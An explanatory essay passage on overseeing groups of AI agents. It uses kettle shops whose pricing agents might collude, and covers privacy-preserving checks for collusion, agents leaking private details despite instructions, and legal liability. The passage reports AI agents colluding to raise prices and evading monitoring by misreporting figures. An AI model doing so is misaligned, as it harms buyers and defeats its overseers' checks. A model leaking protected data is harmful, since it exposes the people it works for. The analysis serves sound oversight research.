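The marketplace could check whether the agents are colluding on kettle prices if every shop disclosed its costs. But shops have good reason to keep their costs secret, and sharing them with rivals through pooled monitoring could make collusion easier, because each agent could work out how low the others can afford to price.

Cryptographers have ways to combine figures without revealing them. In a simple one, the first shop picks a large random number, say 731, adds its profit of £9 per kettle and passes 740 to the second shop. The other three shops add their profits of £10, £10 and £11 in turn, and the last passes 771 back to the first. The first shop subtracts 731 and announces a total of £40, so the average profit is £10 instead of the usual £2. This rules out the innocent explanation without any shop seeing another's figure.

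The method has weaknesses. The first and third shops could work out the second shop's profit by comparing the numbers they sent and received. With only two shops, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. More seriously, colluding shops would simply report £2. The marketplace would need proof, such as a wholesaler's signed invoice. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic claims that could help by letting an agent prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. A shop might similarly prove its costs were below £21 without giving the exact amount.

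Organisations have tested the general idea of sharing patterns instead of raw data. The payments network Swift ran a trial in 2025 in which 13 banks jointly improved their detection of fraud without sharing customer data, according to Reid and colleagues. This is encouraging, but the banks all wanted to catch the same criminals, while sellers that profit from high prices have no such common interest in detection. The trial also did not test whether the banks' own agents behaved well.

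Agents can also reveal private information in ordinary conversation. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which models summarising meetings leaked private details about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect them. It is more reliable to give the agent placeholders instead of names and account numbers, and have a separate program insert the real values only where the recipient is entitled to them. This protects the data, but others can still infer private information from the agent's behaviour. For example, if a purchasing agent accepts £24 and always refuses £25, the seller can more or less work out its budget.

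### Who answers for the group

It is unsettled how far existing law covers groups of agents. Reid and colleagues do not analyse the law, but they observe that many regulatory regimes rest on general principles that nobody has yet worked out how to apply to agents' conduct. They explain that current legal doctrine relies on tracing a harm to a person or organisation that has obligations and that the victim can pursue. This works when one company's agent breaks a contract, but less well when a harm results from many reasonable actions and no participant made the decisive contribution. For example, each kettle shop could say that its agent only looked at public prices and set its own price.

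Company law can hold a firm liable as a single body for what its employees do together, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest creating something similar for groups of agents. The analogy fits a group that works for one business better than a group that works for four competing shops. A company has directors and assets, but the shops have no common management, and treating them as one body could make an honest shop pay for what its rivals did. Compulsory insurance might be fairer to the victims, because it could compensate them before anyone had decided who was to blame. Insurers could also charge more for risky agents if they had enough data to recognise them.

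When a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can stop it alone. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared system and interrupted innocent businesses. An emergency halt is of little use unless it comes early, but an operator that fears being sued over a false alarm may wait for more evidence.
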